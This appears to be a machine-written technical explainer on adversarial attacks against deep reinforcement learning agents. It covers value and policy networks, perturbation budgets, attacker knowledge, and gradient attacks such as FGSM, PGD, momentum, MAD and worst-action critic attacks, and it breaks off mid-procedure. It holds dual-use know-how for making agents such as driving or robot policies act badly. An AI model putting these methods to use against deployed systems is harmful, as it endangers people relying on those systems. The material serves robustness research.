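# Adversarial attacks on the value and policy networks of deep reinforcement learning agents

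## What do an agent's networks estimate, and what can an attacker change?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to judge situations and choose actions, and these networks can take raw inputs such as camera images or joint angles. Researchers have applied it to video games, robot arms, driverless cars, power grids and air traffic control. An adversarial attack makes such an agent act badly by deliberately changing something it depends on, often very slightly. Most attacks alter the agent's input.

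*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) dates the first reports of attacks on trained agents to early 2017. One report was by Behzadan and Munir themselves, and the other was *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). An attacker's options against an agent, called the victim, depend on what the victim's networks compute and which of their outputs determine its actions.

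### States, returns and values

Suppose an agent has to keep a car in its lane. At each time step, the car's state s consists of its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its speed. The agent picks an action a: steer left, hold straight or steer right. The car then moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward, which is 1 if the car is still inside the lane. Once the car crosses the line, the episode ends and the agent receives no further reward. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

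A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It either fixes one action for each state or gives every action a probability, written π(a|s). The agent learns a policy that maximises the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a car that stays in its lane forever collects a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

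The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. Suppose the car has drifted close to the right-hand line, where its policy is to steer left. Steering left keeps the car inside the lines from then on, so Q(s, left) = 10. If the car holds straight for one step, it corrects too late. It stays inside for that step and one more, then crosses the line, so Q(s, straight) = 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Steering right takes it over the line at once, so Q(s, right) = 0. Because the policy steers left here, V(s) = 10. In general, V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probability for each action. The advantage of an action is the difference Q(s,a) − V(s), which is −8.1 for holding straight.

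In the middle of the lane, the three actions would have nearly equal values, since the car has plenty of time to correct a wrong step. An attack that changes the action therefore removes almost all of the victim's return in some states and almost none in others. Image classification lacks this variation because every wrong label counts equally as an error.

A value network learns to estimate these values from experience, using the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a state equals the average, over possible outcomes, of the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. For the car on a safe course, this gives 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation.

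### Which output decides the action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven Atari 2600 games from the screen image. The network takes the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and has one output unit per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. A single pass gives the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the largest, though during training it sometimes picks at random to explore. A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still gives the same rule, using an example with six actions. Because the value estimates directly determine the action, an attacker can make the car go straight instead of left by pushing the estimate of Q(s, straight) above that of Q(s, left).

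A real steering wheel turns to any angle, and no network can have an output unit for each of infinitely many angles. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives this as the reason to prefer actor-critic methods for continuous control. These methods train two networks, or two outputs of one network. The actor maps the observation to an action or to probabilities over actions, and the critic estimates V or Q. What the critic contributes to training differs between algorithms:

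- In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced, the critic estimates Q. Training moves the actor's output towards the action that the critic rates highest.
- In A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the critic estimates V. When an action has led to more reward than V(s) predicted, training makes that action more likely in s. Actor and critic are two output layers of a single network, as *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (2016) describes.
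- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses V in the same way to estimate advantages. Its actor and critic may share layers or be separate.

Standard deployment uses only the actor and not the critic after training, as Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*.

*Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) studies a PPO-trained policy that refines its internal representation for up to eight steps before it acts. The paper proves that replacing the value outputs with any other function, while leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged, does not affect the actions, the number of refinement steps or the expected return. The same input still produces the same internal representation, and therefore the same action probabilities and the same distribution over next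 states. This reasoning applies at each step until the episode ends. Apart from the refinement steps, the proof does not depend on the design of this policy, so it also applies to any agent that computes its actions from observations without using the critic.

A wrong value therefore does harm only if something uses it. This claim applies to replacing the value output, but most attackers change the input, so the actor receives the same false observation as the critic. In an A3C network, where both outputs depend on the same layers, a perturbation meant to distort V can also shift the action probabilities. The harm then comes through the actor, while the distorted value goes unused.

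Many agents use a value estimate when they act. AlphaZero, the board-game program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), has one network with a policy output and a value output, and its search uses both to choose a move. Several recent designs for other agents also use a value estimate after training. In Yang and colleagues' design, a robot arm's actor proposes movements and its critic ranks which of them a search should explore next. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) plays out several continuations for a fixed number of steps, scores each by its collected reward plus the discounted value estimate of its final state, and commits to the one with the highest score. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws two candidate actions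 from a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and the robot executes the one with the higher predicted chance of success. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) trains a state-value network (V) and an action-value network (Q) for a robot, then discards V after training and uses Q to guide the choice of action. The robot's actions can then be affected by errors in Q but not in V.

Some safety filters also rely on a network's estimates. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability that the agent will violate a constraint, and uses that estimate to decide when a recovery policy takes over. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) apply the idea to a robot learning to insert a USB plug. Before each action, their critic estimates the risk and its own uncertainty. If either number reaches its threshold, the recovery policy acts in place of the task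 policy. An attacker who lowered both numbers below their thresholds would let a dangerous action through, and one who raised either to its threshold would block a safe action. Neither attack would require changing the task policy's output. Shithil and Liu use the filter while the robot is still learning, and they tested its reliability under unfamiliar conditions without an attacker.

| Agent | What decides the action | Does anything read a value at deployment? |
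|---|---|---|
| DQN | The largest Q-value | Yes, Q is the decision rule |
| DDPG, A3C, PPO | The actor | No |
| AlphaZero-like agent | A search that uses the policy and value outputs | Yes |
| Actor with candidate selection | The candidate with the highest score | Yes |
| Actor with a safety critic | The actor, unless estimated risk or uncertainty is too high | Yes, the switch to recovery |

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

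An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a set limit, so that a network gives a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, where a change too faint for the human eye can alter the label. For a DQN with input x, the attacker looks for a small change η such that the action with the largest Q-value at x + η differs from the one at x. When actions are continuous, no boundary separates one action from the next, so the attacker instead tries to move the action far from its normal value or to lower the reward that follows.

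The limit on η is the perturbation budget, ε. Three ways of measuring size are common:

- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input coordinate. A budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel, each by at most ε.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of η, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. It allows large changes to a few coordinates.

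To make the three budgets comparable, Huang and colleagues scaled them to the number of input coordinates, d. For an l-infinity budget of ε, they set the l2 budget to ε√d and the l1 budget to εd. An Atari input has d = 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.001, the l2 budget is 0.168 and the l1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 coordinates from black to white. The l1 attacker still has the most options at the same ε, because every change that fits the l-infinity budget also fits the l2 budget, and every change that fits the l2 budget also fits the l1 budget.

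Limits can also apply over time. Behzadan and Munir describe a budget that caps the number of pixels altered per step and allows at most one altered frame in every N frames.

### Observation attacks and other points of entry

A deployed agent rarely has the state itself. It has an observation of the state, through a camera, a GPS receiver or joint sensors, and this gap is where most attacks enter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the observation attack its standard form. The attacker is a function ν that replaces the true state s by a false one, ν(s), from a set B(s) of permitted replacements. In their experiments B(s) contains everything within an l-infinity distance of ε from s. The agent chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), and the world moves on from s. The value of a state under attack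 is then

Ṽ(s) = Σ_a π(a|ν(s)) · Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·Ṽ(s′)]

The function ν appears in one place only, inside the policy. The transition probabilities and the reward R still depend on the true state.

Suppose the car near the right-hand line is 0.8 metres from the centre. For a single step, the attacker shifts the reading to 0.5 metres, a position at which the policy holds straight. The car therefore holds straight, and its expected return falls from 10 to 1.9. A value network that receives the false reading estimates the value of a car at 0.5 metres, which is still 10. The agent's expected return can therefore fall sharply while its estimate stays high. The estimate can also be low in a state where nothing is wrong.

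Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are off. This can happen without an attacker, and the same mathematics covers the worst case of ordinary measurement error, as long as the error stays within B(s).

Other attacks change the world or the agent's effect on it. Behzadan and Munir describe an adversary who changes the true state by rearranging obstacles on a road to redirect a self-driving car. An attacker who controls the actuators can make the wheels turn by a different angle from the one the agent chose. In a game, an opponent's moves also change the true state, and both players may see it correctly. Related research on robust Markov decision processes lets the transition probabilities vary within a set while the agent still observes the true state. Zhang and colleagues consider that model better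 suited to changes in physical parameters such as mass or length.

The distinction between attacks on observations and attacks on the environment is not always clear. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy. The paint physically changes the environment, but it affects the agent as an observation attack would, because it does not change the car's position, the shape of the road or the reward.

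### What the attacker knows, and when the attack takes place

The usual division is between white-box attackers, who have the victim's weights and can compute gradients through its networks, and black-box attackers, who do not. Some authors put a grey-box level between the two, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do in their survey. The black-box category is wide, and it helps to separate what such an attacker may have:

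- the training environment, the algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, but not the random starting weights, so that the attacker can train a close relative of the victim;
- the training environment alone, so that the attacker has to train a surrogate with an algorithm of their own choosing;
- the ability to submit inputs to the victim and read its outputs;
- recordings of what the victim observed and did.

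Huang and colleagues define the two levels with access to the environment. The list runs roughly from more knowledge to less, but the levels are not strictly ordered. An attacker with recordings needs no simulator, and one with a simulator may never have watched the victim act. Behzadan and Munir therefore treat knowledge of the agent and knowledge of the environment separately. An attacker who knows the rules of Pong can predict the coming states and plan a sequence of perturbations if they see all of the victim's moves, but may not manage it if their view of those moves is delayed or noisy.

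If the deployed system contains only the actor, an attacker who steals it has white-box access to every weight that decides the action, but not to the critic that estimates value.

Behzadan and Munir also distinguish passive from active attacks. A passive attacker only observes inputs and outputs to infer the policy or its settings, while an active attacker tries to change the victim's behaviour. A passive attack can prepare for an active one, because the attacker can build a copy of the policy from the observations and use the copy's gradients.

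Attacks also differ in when they happen. A test-time attack targets an agent that has finished training and whose weights no longer change. In a training-time attack, or poisoning, the attacker interferes with learning by forging rewards, inserting false transitions into the memory of past experience or altering genuine ones. For example, if a self-driving car's reward depends on its GPS distance from the destination, a false GPS signal during training teaches it the wrong route. A PPO agent does not use V at test time, but during training it uses V to compute the advantage estimates behind the policy updates, so a corrupted V can change the actor. Salla and Stepputtis exclude this case from their proposition for a similar reason: changing the value targets during training can change the layers that the actor shares with the value network.

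### How to read the scores

Most experiments use one of two families of tasks, and a budget means something different in each. In Atari games, the inputs are pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255, which is one grey level of an 8-bit image. The budget of 0.001 in Huang and colleagues' work is about a quarter of a grey level. Rounding to 8 bits erases a change that small, so an attacker who can alter only the 8-bit pixels of the final image could not make it.

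The other family runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make simple robots hop, walk or reach. The inputs are positions and velocities in different units, so experimenters first normalise them, commonly by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget ε of 0.075 then means 7.5 per cent of a coordinate's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues used 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, 0.2 for the four-legged Ant and 1.5 for the Reacher arm. Tasks also differ in their number of input coordinates, from 17 in Walker2d to 376 in Humanoid, so the same ε does not make two tasks equally hard to defend.

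Experiments nearly always report the reward summed over an episode and averaged over several episodes. This average is called the natural reward when there is no attack and the attack reward when there is one. Huang and colleagues averaged ten episodes per result, and Zhang and colleagues averaged fifty. Huang and colleagues state that they did not discount the rewards, so their scores are not on the scale of V or Q. The Q-values of the original DQN differ from the score even more, because Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to +1, 0 or −1 during training and then evaluated the agent on the unmodified game, so a Q-value of 5 does not correspond to five points in the game.

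Each task also has its own scoring scale. Pong scores run from −21, when the agent loses without winning a point, to +21. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary PPO agent earned about 5,271 on Humanoid, with a standard deviation of 1,074 between episodes. An unattacked DDPG agent scored −4.37 on Reacher, and a percentage loss has no clear meaning when the starting score is negative.

The spread between episodes also leaves out variation between training runs. Two agents trained with the same algorithm and settings can differ a good deal because they started from different random weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained at least fifteen PPO agents per environment and compared medians and quartiles. For DDPG, they trained eleven and reported the one with the median attack reward. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm and kept at most three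 of the best, so their scores describe successful agents rather than typical ones.

An attack reward depends on the attack used. When experimenters try several attacks and report the lowest average reward, they give an upper estimate of what the victim would earn against the strongest attacker within the budget. A low figure shows that the victim has a weakness, but a high one may mean either that the victim is robust or that nobody has yet tried an effective attack.

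## How does a gradient attack make the policy choose a wrong action?

An attacker who has the victim's weights can compute the gradient of a chosen output, which measures how fast that output would rise as each input coordinate increased with the others held fixed. A gradient attack uses this gradient to shift the observation until the network selects a different action. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. Researchers developed FGSM for image classifiers. A model with no hidden layers is enough to show why it works.

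### The linear case

Suppose a linear model gives an input x the score w·x, which is the sum of all coordinates multiplied by their weights. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the largest increase comes from raising every coordinate that has a positive weight and lowering every coordinate that has a negative one, each by the full ε:

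η = ε·sign(w)

Each coordinate then adds ε times the size of its weight, and these contributions don't cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, gives the total as ε·m·n for n coordinates with an average weight size of m. The effect therefore grows with the number of coordinates, although none of them changes by more than ε.

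An Atari observation has 28,224 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the sign-aligned change moves the score by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.28. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most contributions would cancel. The expected change would be zero, and the typical change, for weights of equal size, would be √28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0017. The aligned change is larger by a factor of √28,224 = 168. If the score is the lead of "up" over "down" in Pong, the aligned change would reverse a lead of 0.2, while a random change with the same ε would almost never do so.

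The attacker gains less from choosing the signs well when the policy has fewer inputs. By the same calculation, the advantage over random signs is about 19-fold for Humanoid's 376 inputs and about fourfold for Walker2d's 17.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared FGSM with random noise on an A3C agent that played Pong from a single frame of 42 × 42 pixels. For these 1,764 inputs, the linear calculation gives FGSM a 42-fold advantage over noise with random signs. Noise drawn between 0 and 0.02 barely affected the agent, while noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered its score. FGSM, tested at budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at much lower levels. These results roughly fit the calculation, although the noise only brightened pixels, so its contributions did not cancel as they would with random signs.

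A deep network is not linear, but FGSM treats it as if it were near the current input. For a loss J, which is high when the network's output is wrong, the approximation is

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇J(x)

The best perturbation is then ε·sign(∇J(x)), which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because designers choose components that behave almost linearly, which makes the networks easier to train. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where FGSM is exact, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. A multilayer network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the perturbed images at the same ε, so the linear approximation worked well there too.

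### The best step under each norm

Write g for the gradient of the loss and d for the number of inputs. Using the scaled budgets described earlier, Huang and colleagues give the best step under each norm:

- **l-infinity:** η = ε·sign(g). Every coordinate changes by the full ε, however small its slope.
- **l2:** η = ε√d·g/‖g‖₂. The perturbation is parallel to the gradient, so coordinates with steeper slopes change more.
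- **l1:** the attacker ranks the coordinates by the size of their slopes and pushes the steepest ones to their maximum or minimum until the budget εd runs out.

If all 28,224 weights in the example had size 0.01, each of these steps would move the score by 0.28. The norms differ in effect only when some inputs matter more than others. If half the weights were zero and the other half had size 0.02, the average would still be 0.01 and the l-infinity step would still move the score by 0.28, but the l2 step would move it by 0.40 and the l1 step by 0.56. The l1 figure assumes that the chosen pixels can change by a full unit in the direction the attack needs, but a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter.

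An l1 perturbation can be easy to see and still look plausible. In one Pong frame from Huang and colleagues' experiments, the best l1 perturbation added a false ball below the real one, and the DQN missed the real ball.

### A label for a policy

To attack a classifier, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label. A game frame comes with no correct action attached. Huang and colleagues used the victim's own preferred action a* as the label, which *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, describes as assuming that the attacked policy is optimal. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*:

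J = −log π(a*|x)

If the policy gives a* a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. A perturbation that raises the loss to 1.2 lowers that probability to 0.3, and the other actions share the remaining 0.7.

When the victim plays badly, pushing it away from its preferred action may help it. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested a PPO agent that had never learned to land well in LunarLander, a simulated landing task with eight inputs, as part of *RoAd-RL*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. Averaged over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, the agent's return was 1.28 times its unattacked return under FGSM and 1.43 times under a multi-step attack. They warn against reading this as robustness and suggest that small perturbations acted as helpful noise. Another possible reason is that the attack treats the agent's preferred action as the correct label, and for this agent that action may have been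 a poor one.

A DQN needs one further device. It takes the action with the largest Q-value, so its policy gives that action a probability of exactly 1. A tiny change in the input almost never alters which Q-value is largest, and the probability stays at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for almost every input and gives the attacker no direction. Huang and colleagues replaced the hard maximum with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into smoothly varying probabilities:

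p(a) = exp(Q(x,a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(x,b))

Only the attacker's calculation uses these probabilities. The victim goes on taking the action with the largest Q-value.

For the car near the right-hand line, the Q-values are 10 for left, 1.9 for straight and 0 for right. The softmax gives left a probability of 0.99965, straight 0.00030 and right 0.00005. The loss is tiny, but its gradient is no longer zero:

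∇J = Σ_{a≠a*} p(a)·(∇Q(x,a) − ∇Q(x,a*))

Each term in the gradient raises one rival action relative to the preferred one. FGSM keeps only the sign of each coordinate, so the gradient's small size does not weaken the step.

### The white-box results of 2017

Huang and colleagues tested these attacks on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update moves the policy. All the agents had the same network architecture. The attacker knew the weights and perturbed the input at test time.

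Every combination of game and algorithm tested was vulnerable. In many cases, an l-infinity attack with ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. At the same ε, l1 attacks lowered scores the most, often by changing a few pixels a great deal. DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially to l-infinity attacks in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The attacks also worked, though less well, when the gradients came from a separately trained agent.

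The comparison between algorithms is less certain than the overall finding because each combination of algorithm and game had few agents, and A3C on Seaquest had only one. An algorithm's apparent weakness could partly reflect a particular training run.

Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation, accepting that it would succeed less often than slower methods. Their scores therefore measure the damage done by one approximate step, and a white-box attacker using a stronger method could do more.

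### Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses the slopes at the original observation. Once the input has moved, some slopes may have changed sign, and a single large step cannot take account of that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

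x^{k+1} = Π[x^k + α·sign(∇J(x^k))]

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any coordinate outside the budget back to the budget's edge. FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and attackers can restart it several times and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

To test how much the starting point matters when attacking image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five images from two standard datasets. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out isolated perturbations with a much higher loss. Because they measured only the loss on single images, their results do not establish that PGD finds the perturbations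 that most reduce an agent's reward over an episode.

Zhang and colleagues applied PGD to DQN agents with the same softmax device. The attacker fixes a* at the unperturbed observation and takes K steps of size ε/K, each of which raises the loss on a*. With ten steps and a budget of one grey level, the average scores of ordinary DQN agents collapsed:

| Game | Natural reward | Reward under 10-step PGD |
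|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 |

FGSM and PGD remain the usual tests. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), for example, applies both to a DQN variant that regulates voltage in a power grid. More steps do not always do more damage. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, a DQN agent on LunarLander kept 79 per cent of its normal return under FGSM and 85 per cent under ten-step PGD, averaged over the budgets. A soft actor-critic (SAC) agent, which has continuous actions, kept 97 per cent under FGSM but only 59 per cent under PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was enough to carry the DQN's input across a sensitive decision boundary, while repeated steps could exploit the smooth output of the SAC actor. Their PGD also used steps of ε/10, so a coordinate whose slope changes sign along the way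 never reaches the edge of the budget, whereas FGSM moves every coordinate there in one step.

On a highway-driving task with 25 inputs, the same attacks barely affected any of the agents. The PPO agent's relative return was 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including defences that substantially alter the observation. This may mean that the policy hardly uses its observations, in which case the result is poor evidence of robustness.

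A gradient attack can also fail because the gradients are uninformative. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers with a policy-gradient method that rewarded each correct label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a six-layer network trained in the ordinary way kept 5 per cent accuracy under PGD, while one trained by reinforcement learning kept 56 per cent. The second network had smaller gradients, and their direction changed erratically from step to step. Perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers fooled it too, so harmful perturbations still existed. Each image was a one-step task, so the size of the effect may differ in agents that act over long episodes, but a tester who reports only PGD could also mistake uninformative gradients for robustness in those agents.

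### Momentum and adaptive steps

Repeated steps can stall at a perturbation that no small change improves, although a better one lies elsewhere in the budget. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, addressed this by letting each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one:

g_{k+1} = μ·g_k + ∇J(x^k)/‖∇J(x^k)‖₁

x^{k+1} = x^k + α·sign(g_{k+1})

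The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated direction carries over to the next step. With μ = 0, the method reduces to repeated FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its l1 norm keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the sum. If a coordinate's slope has been positive for several steps and then turns slightly negative, the accumulated value stays positive and the coordinate keeps moving in the same direction.

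Dong and colleagues attacked an image classifier whose weights they knew. One-step FGSM succeeded on 72.3 per cent of images, and repeated FGSM succeeded on 100 per cent, with or without momentum. When they tried the same altered images on a different classifier, momentum raised the success rate of repeated FGSM from 22.8 to 48.8 per cent.

Another variant uses Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient at the point the accumulated direction would reach next. Korkmaz introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Nesterov Momentum Adversarial Perturbations in the Deep Reinforcement Learning Domain*. In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues combined a random first step with three kinds of update: plain gradients, momentum, and Adam, which also adapts the step size for each coordinate. They attacked DQN agents on three Atari games and a PPO agent on a MuJoCo walking task at every time step,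 and the momentum version performed best overall. They found momentum especially useful with continuous actions and in targeted attacks, where the attacker tries to cause one particular action.

Speed matters more when attacking an agent than in image classification because the attacker has to finish computing each perturbation before the agent acts. Ali and colleagues report that their attacks ran nine times faster than the Carlini–Wagner method, an optimisation that searches for a very small successful perturbation.

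### The maximal action difference attack

When actions are continuous, the attacker has no list of actions from which to take a label. A PPO actor for a walking robot typically outputs the mean μ(s) of a Gaussian distribution over joint torques. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the torques vary around that mean. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack of Zhang and colleagues searches for the permitted observation ŝ whose action distribution differs most from the one for the true observation s. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

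Zhang and colleagues assume that Σ does not depend on the state. Most terms of the general formula then cancel, leaving

D_KL = ½·(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

If the torques vary independently, this is half the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. A shift of 0.3 in a torque contributes 4.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.125 if it is 0.6. The attack therefore concentrates on the joints that the policy normally controls most precisely. DDPG's actor outputs a single action without randomness, so the attack replaces Σ with the identity matrix and maximises the ordinary squared distance between actions.

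The attack follows from a theorem in the same work. Under the optimal adversary, the loss of value in any state is at most

2·[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]·R_max·D_TV

R_max is the largest possible absolute reward. D_TV is the largest total variation distance between the normal and attacked policies that the attacker can create in any state. This distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. It is hard to compute for most distributions, but it never exceeds √(D_KL/2), so the KL divergence can be used instead.

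The theorem guarantees that a policy loses little reward if its actions barely change, but a large change in action may cause only a small loss. The bound is also loose. For the car, with γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, it multiplies the total variation distance D_TV by 182, although the car can never lose more than 10. Once the attacker can push D_TV above about 0.055, the bound exceeds 10 and is no longer useful.

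Ordinary gradient steps cannot start this attack from ŝ = s. The two distributions are identical there, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient, which contains the factor μ(ŝ) − μ(s), is also zero. Suppose an actor has one input, a mean of μ(s) = 2s and a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker shifts the input by δ, the divergence is 2δ² and its slope is 4δ. The slope is zero at δ = 0, but it is 0.04 at δ = 0.01, where a gradient step increases the shift. FGSM on a policy with discrete actions avoids this problem because it compares the policy's output with a distribution that puts all probability on a*, which the softmax never quite reaches.

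Because the gradient is zero at the first step, Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. The first step therefore goes in a random direction. From the second step on, the gradient is usually nonzero and moves the observation in a direction that changes the action more. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker takes the sign of the noisy gradient and clips the result to the permitted range.

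*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an attack that avoids the zero gradient differently. It picks a target action and changes the observation to move the actor's output closer to it. The squared distance between the output and the target has a nonzero gradient from the start, as long as the target differs from the normal action.

### Changed actions that cost nothing

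The losses in this section measure how far the output has moved from its normal value and do not include the reward. An attacker who maximises them may therefore use the whole perturbation budget on harmless changes. For example, Kos and Song checked Pong's six actions by hand and found that they have only three effects: move up, move down and stay still. An attack that switches the agent from one "up" action to the other counts as a success under these losses, but the paddle moves exactly as before.

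Using a softmax can also bias the attack towards less harmful mistakes. In the gradient for the car, each rival action's term is weighted by that action's probability, so going straight, with a value of 1.9, counts nearly seven times as much as steering right, with a value of 0. If the input affects both Q-values about equally strongly, the attack mainly promotes going straight, which is the second-best action and so the least harmful mistake.

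MAD also doesn't account for how harmful a change in action is. Suppose the car's actor outputs a steering angle. Steering five degrees further left than usual gives the same KL divergence as steering five degrees further right, but near the right-hand line, only steering right takes the car straight out of its lane. If the actor is roughly linear around the current observation, both changes are equally easy to produce, and the random first step determines which one the attack produces. This may partly explain why MAD's effect varies so much between tasks. It cut an ordinary PPO agent's average score from 5,271 to 1,140 on Humanoid but only from 4,620 to 4,469 on Walker2d.

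A targeted attack can aim for the most harmful action only if the attacker knows which action that is. Ali and colleagues chose their target actions at random. Against a DQN, an attacker can do better by reading the Q-values and targeting the action with the lowest one. A PPO actor's probabilities show how likely it is to take each action, but not how much reward the agent would lose by taking it.

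## How are value estimates attacked, and how do they guide an attack?

An attacker can target the value estimates of an agent that uses them to act, such as a DQN. A PPO agent does not use its critic after training, but the critic can still guide an attack because it contains information about how much a wrong action would reduce the agent's reward. A critic attack uses this information to choose the perturbation, whereas the losses behind FGSM and MAD leave it out.

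### The worst-action attack

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, developed critic attacks for DQN-type and DDPG agents. They point out that an agent has a worst action in each state, unlike a classifier, which has no worst label. Their attack tries to make the agent take this action, which they define as the one with the lowest Q-value. This works only if the Q-values are roughly correct, so they assume a well-trained agent.

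When actions are discrete, the attacker turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and minimises the loss

J_w = −log π(a_w|x)

where a_w is the worst action. For the car near the right-hand line, the loss that Huang and colleagues used mainly promoted going straight, the less costly mistake. The softmax gives steering left nearly all of the probability, so the gradient of J_w is almost exactly ∇Q(x, left) − ∇Q(x, right). A step against this gradient raises the estimate for steering right relative to the one for steering left.

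An attack aimed at the worst action can fail where one aimed at a less harmful action would succeed. Suppose the budget lets the attacker close a Q-value gap of at most 9 between steering left and any one alternative. Steering right has a Q-value 10 lower than steering left, so under an attack aimed at it, the car may still steer left and correct its course. Going straight is only 8.1 lower, so an attack aimed at it would succeed. An attacker with enough time could try every action as a target and keep the perturbation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state.

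Pattanaik and colleagues include a check of this kind, but only along one direction. They describe it for a double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses a second, slowly updated copy of its network during training:

1. Compute the gradient of J_w at the true observation and scale it to length 1.
2. Draw several random step lengths and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
3. For each altered observation, find the action that the victim would take.
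4. Look up that action's Q-value in the true state, using the slowly updated copy, and keep the observation with the lowest value.

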